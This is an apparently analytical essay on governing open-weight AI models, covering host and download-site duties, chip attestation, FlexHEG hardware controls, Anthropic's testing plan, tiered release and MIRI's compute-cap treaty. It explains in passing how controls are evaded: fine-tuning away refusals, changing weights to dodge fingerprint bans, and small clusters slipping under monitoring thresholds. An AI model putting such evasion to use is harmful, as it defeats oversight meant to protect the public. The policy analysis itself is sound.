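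A government could require companies that host open models to check for dangerous requests, keep records and report serious misuse. This would catch people who want to use a large model without running it themselves, who are probably the majority. Determined attackers could move to a careless foreign host, or rent chips and load the weights themselves.

Duties on hosts are the most intrusive of these controls because a person or program has to read the prompts. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs. Among closed services, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Many hospitals and law firms choose open models to avoid such logs. A reasonable law would let them run a model on rented chips without anyone reading their requests, but an attacker could then do the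 same.

Liability is an alternative to detailed rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a company that supplies it commercially can be liable for a defect even if it was not at fault. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Gomes expects the directive to apply to companies that host open models, sell them or offer fine-tuning. That would give them a reason to add safeguards without regulators having to monitor them. But a victim would have to show that a defect in the model caused the damage, which is hard when a criminal misused a model that worked as intended.

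### Duties on download sites

Rules could require a site such as Hugging Face to delete dangerous models, check who downloads the most capable models, or delay new uploads until somebody has tested them. These rules would mostly affect casual users and companies, who are unlikely to use a model that the site has removed for safety reasons.

Recognising a banned model is difficult, though. A site can block an exact copy by comparing files, but compressing or slightly fine-tuning the model produces a different file. The site would have to test suspicious uploads, and it already hosts more than three million models.

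People can also get the files elsewhere. At one gigabit per second, K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download, and a compressed 27-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes. Anyone who has the files can pass them on over a file-sharing network or on a disk. Controls on downloads work best before copies spread, so they are closer to restrictions on release than to controls on use.

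A register of downloads would show who downloaded a model but not what they did with it, which makes it less intrusive than reading prompts. But it would list thousands of researchers and journalists for every criminal, and a government might be tempted to treat everyone on it as a suspect.

### How a chip can prove what it is running

The methods so far depend on companies, and none works on a machine that its user owns. Controls built into chips could. Most of the proposals rely on attestation, which lets a chip prove to somebody elsewhere what it is running:

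1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature.
3. A protected part of the system calculates a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if even one weight changes.
4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint with its secret key.
5. An inspector checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with that of a known model.

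*KNOX* (2026) extends this to individual answers by also fingerprinting each input and output. An inspector can then confirm that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights. This would help a host prove to customers that it hasn't secretly swapped the model or removed a filter trained into it.

Attestation is much less useful for finding dangerous models. Removing K3's refusals gives it an unknown fingerprint, but so does training it on medical terms for a clinic. If chips ran only models with approved fingerprints, people couldn't freely modify models, and allowing them to do so is one of the main reasons to publish weights. If chips blocked only models with banned fingerprints, changing a single weight would get around the rule.

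Nvidia's H100 already has built-in keys and can sign such reports. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that protected computing on these chips didn't yet work across several chips, and K3 needs several to run. Similar protected areas in Intel's processors have had repeated security flaws. Ansari found in May that the model services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon did not offer customers this kind of attestation.

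### The FlexHEG design

The most developed proposal for chips that can also enforce rules is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would seal one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chips would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device could erase its keys or permanently disable itself.

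The owner or a regulator could load rules into the guarantee processor. For example, a licence might allow a certain number of operations over three months. The processor would count them down, and the chip would slow or stop when the allowance ran out. One licensing proposal would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. The chip could check the licence itself, so it wouldn't need a constant internet connection.

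FlexHEG could protect privacy better than a host that reads prompts, because the processor could confirm that a job used fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the data or the model. It would cover new data-centre chips wherever they are, including outside the cloud, but not laptops, ordinary servers or chips from manufacturers that didn't take part.

Nobody has built the full system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the devices as "conceptual". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers changes to existing chips' hardware, firmware or software, which could come sooner.

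### Gomes's argument for governing chips instead of weights

Gomes thinks chips with built-in controls would make it safer to let weights spread than to restrict them. Gomes mainly worries that restricting weights would only move risky uses to places with less oversight. If the controls are in the hardware, anyone can have the weights and governments can still see how people use large amounts of compute.

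Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a threshold. The most capable models would run only on registered installations, to prevent unauthorised copies. Chips would also have to confirm regularly that they comply, or lose some of their functions.

These rules cover only part of the problem. Gomes also argues that restricting weights leaves a deeper weakness in place, because fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from both open and closed models. Such fine-tuning uses far too little compute to trigger a rule about large training runs. The rule against unauthorised copies would cover more cases, but it would make open weights less open, because a person could download K3 freely and still need permission to run it. For a country that wants independence from foreign suppliers, such a model may be little better than a closed one.

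Gomes is right that a restriction on weights doesn't stop anyone who already has them. But governments could adopt that restriction now, whereas the proposed hardware doesn't exist yet. According to an estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, metering of this kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work started today, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, a home computer may well run a model as capable as K3.

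Old chips without the controls are a further problem. Gomes compares them to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which countries phased out over several years. The comparison is reasonable for training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, and every chip sold after a certain date had the controls, the older chips' share of all computing power after t years would be:

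share = 1 / 2.5^t

That is 40% after one year, 16% after two and under 3% after four, even if nobody threw away any old chips. A developer limited to old chips would soon fall behind. But for running a published model, the number of old chips matters more than their share. A million leftover H200s could run more than 60,000 copies of K3.

### Control over the controls

A bad regulator could abuse its control over chips that need a licence to run. Gomes cites a warning that governments could use hardware controls to watch or shut down any computing they find inconvenient. Even friendly countries might avoid chips that a foreign power can disable. If chips needed a licence, an order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June could also stop models that people had downloaded.

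Gomes would prevent any single government from activating the controls and would give civil society groups seats on the oversight body. These are sensible conditions, but the countries that design and make the chips would have to agree to share power over them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that many states would accept remote disabling at all. If states refused, buyers would have a reason to prefer chips without the controls, and governments would lose track of the machines they most wanted to monitor.

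Controls that only record how much a chip is used are less dangerous than controls that can stop it from working, and easier to introduce. The records still reveal something about the chip's owner, but nobody can use them to shut down the computers at a newspaper or a hospital.

### Large operations and single questions

All these hardware methods detect large amounts of computing better than they detect harmful content. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) explains that attestation can confirm only quantities a machine can meter, such as operations, tokens or running time. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what it means and how someone uses it.

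Someone who rents 16 H200s to ask K3 one dangerous question would use about 4 chip-hours, which would cost $16 at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. Loading the model takes 13 minutes, and generating a 2,000-token answer at 17 tokens per second takes another two. A criminal group running 1,000 copies of a hacking agent for a month would need about 300 chips, at 54 requests for every 16 chips. It would use nearly 220,000 chip-hours and spend almost $900,000, roughly 55,000 times as much as the person asking one question. Better software would reduce the chip-hours needed for both jobs.

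A cloud company could ask about large jobs without bothering most of its customers. But a compute threshold low enough to catch a single question to a model would also catch almost everyone who rents a server to try out a new model. The company could pick out that question only by reading it, which the user can prevent by running the model privately.

Even a large operation can escape notice if a small model is good enough for it. For example, someone can write thousands of fake social media comments on a few gaming PCs, using a model smaller than K3. The thresholds would also need regular updates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the same number of chips now supports more agents.

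Hardware controls work better against hacking campaigns that need many copies of a large model than against biological weapons, where a few correct answers might be enough. Someone who has those answers still needs DNA, equipment and a place to work, and the companies that supply these are more likely to notice a weapons project than the company that rented out the chips is.

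## Proposals that combine compute controls with release rules

Chip controls do little to stop someone from asking a published model a single dangerous question, and release rules bind only developers that a government can reach. Several proposals therefore combine the two, with different aims. Anthropic wants to keep China behind in AI and to test the strongest models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would allow a model to be more open when there is stronger evidence that it is safe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop frontier training. Others would use public money and computing power to get more open models.

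### Anthropic's three measures

In July 2026 Dario Amodei set out three measures in Anthropic's statement on open weights. The United States would stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It would also act against industrial-scale distillation. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would have to be tested for safety before release.

The chip and distillation measures are mainly about which country has the strongest AI, while testing is about misuse and misalignment.

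The details of the testing measure come from two documents published in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over those four dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

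The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

The financial conditions exempt start-ups and universities, but they could also exempt a company that trains a model with ten times the threshold compute, because a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $280 million. Amodei's July wording, "all sufficiently capable models", is broader, but he gives no test for what counts as sufficient.

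OpenAI also published a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the framework's evaluator could not block a release. Whether an evaluator can block a release matters most for open weights, because a government can't reverse their release.

### Tiers based on evidence of safety

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in effect propose three levels of access, and they reject a single rule for all open models. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others.

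| What the evidence shows | Who gets access |
|---|---|
| The model is below the safety thresholds | Anyone can download the weights |
| The model is above a threshold but has clear scientific value | Vetted researchers download the weights, or use the model in a closed environment without getting them |
| No form of open access is safe enough | The weights stay private |

The middle level borrows from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check who researchers are and hold them to security standards.

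National AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, because formal international standards take too long. They could use safety cases, a method the UK's AI Security Institute has developed. In a safety case, a developer makes a precise claim, for instance that a beginner could not use the model to make a known pathogen, then presents evidence and argues that it supports the claim. Specialists in biological and chemical weapons would help write the scenarios.

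Compute plays only a small part in this scheme, since a model's tier depends on its capabilities and safeguards. But somebody has to decide which of the thousands of new models need a safety case, and a compute threshold like the EU's could make that easy.

Enforcement is the weak point. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, but their tiers would not change this until governments made them compulsory.

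Thinking Machines, the American start-up behind the open model Inkling, already follows a voluntary version. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it had four outside organisations test Inkling and then trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The altered model was no more dangerous than open models already available, so the company published the weights. (This is the comparison that lets risk build up over many releases.)

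For stronger models, Thinking Machines plans to start with monitored access and then offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers modify a model that stays on the company's servers. This gives customers much of the benefit of open weights, and the company can still revoke their access. It would publish the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. The company admits it has not settled what evidence should justify each step, a difficult question for any tiered scheme.

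### A treaty that caps training

Some older proposals would limit training compute worldwide. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Countries that signed would restrict chip exports to those that didn't.

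Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
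| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, took about three times the limit for new models.

To enforce the limits, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues chose this size so that an undeclared cluster would be too slow for a banned run. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so the time to reach 10^22 FLOP is:

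10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about a week

Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 100 times as long, or two years. Clusters this small may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, but say that locating those with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

The United States and China would run the treaty's council by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. If a country broke the limits, even one that had never signed the treaty, members could use sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

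The draft bans publishing research that would make training far more efficient, but it doesn't ban publishing weights. A ban on publishing weights would be largely unnecessary for new frontier models, because nobody could legally train them. For models that are already public, Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using them and aim only to prevent large modifications.

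Small modifications would escape monitoring, since removing the refusals from a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B can take as little as 1/400 of the compute at which monitoring begins. But undeclared clusters would also be limited to the memory of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3's files take up 1,560 gigabytes, so running the whole model on AI chips would require a declared facility, though a version compressed to 875 gigabytes would fit below the limit. Inspectors would in any case be looking for banned training rather than harmful questions put to the model.

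### Public support for open models

A government can also use compute to encourage open releases. The House committees that investigated Chinese models recommended public computing power for American open developers. A developer that gives its weights away can't easily earn back the cost of training. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open developers struggle to raise money for this reason.

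A government could also lend public computing power only to developers that agree, before they train a model, to filter dangerous biology out of the training data and to accept outside tests before publication. A company with enough chips of its own could refuse the offer, so these conditions would probably reach smaller developers first.

Hedlin prefers an advance market commitment. The government would set criteria for performance and safety and promise to pay developers that deliver an open model meeting them. He thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars. The government would lose nothing if a project failed, but developers would still have to obtain the chips before being paid. Hedlin also wants federal agencies to favour American open models where these suit their work. He wants closed developers to consider selling American open developers the right to distil their models.

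The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering the leading laboratories protection from antitrust law, rather than money, in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want to cooperate on safety and on preventing theft, but worry that competition regulators will object, a problem that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also describes. With a predictable schedule, start-ups and hospitals could plan around American releases, and competition among hosting companies would keep prices low.

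The think tank argues that American models would also be safer. It cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American models. This difference matters to a company if strangers will try to manipulate its chatbot, but it matters less for public safety because attackers can remove a downloaded model's refusals.

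Manhattan Institute researchers admit that the releases would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. They think such models exist but that the range is narrow. It may have narrowed further, because the best Chinese open model was only about two months behind the closed frontier in November. An American competitor would therefore have to be close to what the laboratories sell. A laboratory that values antitrust protection less than its best products would decline the trade.

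*Position* (2025) makes a more modest proposal, which would require frontier laboratories to publish small models that resemble their large ones. Researchers could use the small models to study safety, but these models would not compete with the open-weight Kimi models.

### One Chinese release under each proposal

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, partly on answers it collected from a closed American model through fake accounts. Its model is three months behind the best closed models, and the company plans to publish the weights next week.

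| Proposal | Before or during training | In the final week | Does it need China's agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's measures | Fewer chips and less distillation might have made the model weaker or later | A failed test stops the release only if China enforces the result | Not for chips and distillation, but for testing |
| Tiered release | The developer learns which thresholds apply | The developer makes a safety case, and publishes, restricts or withholds the weights | Yes, unless the developer takes part voluntarily |
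| MIRI's draft treaty | The run is illegal, at 30 times the limit | Members can demand that the company stop, and act against its data centre if it refuses | Yes |
| Public support and the antitrust trade | No direct effect | The release goes ahead, but users may have an American alternative | No |

Only measures that need China's agreement could stop this release. American officials might test the model while it is available only as a hosted service, as they did with Kimi K3, but a bad result would merely warn people. They could also ban American companies from using it, but Amodei opposes such a ban and it wouldn't stop criminals.

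Chip and distillation measures have to work months before a model is released. If they fail to prevent the training run, punishing the company for distillation might deter the next run but would not affect the weights it has already trained. If they work, the company might publish a similar model six months later than it otherwise would have, giving defenders more time.

Amodei accepts that testing must be global to be effective and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since a pandemic would hurt China too. But his package makes the negotiation harder because it asks China to cooperate on tests while the United States cuts off China's supply of chips. MIRI's draft offers China more. Members could keep buying and using AI chips under inspection, and China would have the same veto as the United States. In return, both countries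 would have to give up frontier training, and neither has shown willingness to do so.

If the developer were American, the antitrust trade might even require it to publish a model like this one, if the model passed the evaluation. Under Anthropic's plan, a government could block the release if the company met the financial conditions. A tiered system could become law without a treaty.

### Would testing protect the large companies?

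Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules keep out the largest companies' competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) adds that laboratories with closed models stand to benefit.

Amodei replies that the tests would cover closed models too and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and academia. He also says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. The exemptions address much of the complaint about small companies, but a large open developer would still be at a disadvantage. If a closed model failed a test, its developer could add monitoring and try again, while an open developer could rely only on safeguards built into the weights. This disadvantage isn't unfair in itself, because it reflects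 a real difference in risk, but it also benefits companies like Anthropic.

The antitrust trade could also favour large companies, because it lets the biggest laboratories cooperate. The Manhattan Institute responds that regular open releases would create more competition among everyone else. That depends on the laboratories publishing models that people want to use, but they would have a commercial reason to publish the weakest ones the agreement allowed.

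### Too weak or too drastic

Scher and colleagues think testing finished models comes too late. They argue that governments should stop training well before a dangerous ability appears, because nobody can reliably predict when it will. They also think a cap on compute is too weak by itself. With methods improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. They therefore propose restricting research as well.

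A ban on research, with officials tracking what scientists work on, is a serious threat to civil liberties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but consider the alternative worse, because as few as one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence may arrive soon. For those mainly worried about hacking or home-made pathogens, the treaty goes much further than necessary.

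It would also take a long time to negotiate. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest starting with steps such as notice of large training runs and shared American and Chinese standards for open-weight models that might help people make biological weapons. There is some support for preparing for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Their request falls well short of endorsing a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

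Hedlin thinks strong American open models would make an agreement easier to reach, because if China alone had such models, an American proposal to regulate them would look like an excuse to hold back Chinese industry. This is plausible, but the United States would be adding to the supply of capable open models while it waited for a deal that might never be reached.

### Pushing users towards less supervised models

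The July industry letter warns that restrictions on open weights would drive innovation overseas, according to the news site Forkast. Hedlin fears that if the United States abandoned open models, China would supply the world with more dangerous ones. Users already have a financial reason to switch to Chinese models. Forkast put DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens in July, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

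Amodei and Özcan et al. can answer that they don't propose a general ban and most open models would remain available. A school or a small company would notice little change. The objection is stronger for people who need the most capable open models, such as security researchers. If an American developer has to keep its weights private for months while a similar Chinese model is free to download, many of these users will choose the Chinese one.

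How much a testing rule pushes users toward foreign models therefore depends partly on how long the tests take. A two-week test would do little harm to an American developer and could still catch a model more dangerous than anything already public. A long delay would protect hardly anyone if the model were no more capable than its Chinese rivals.
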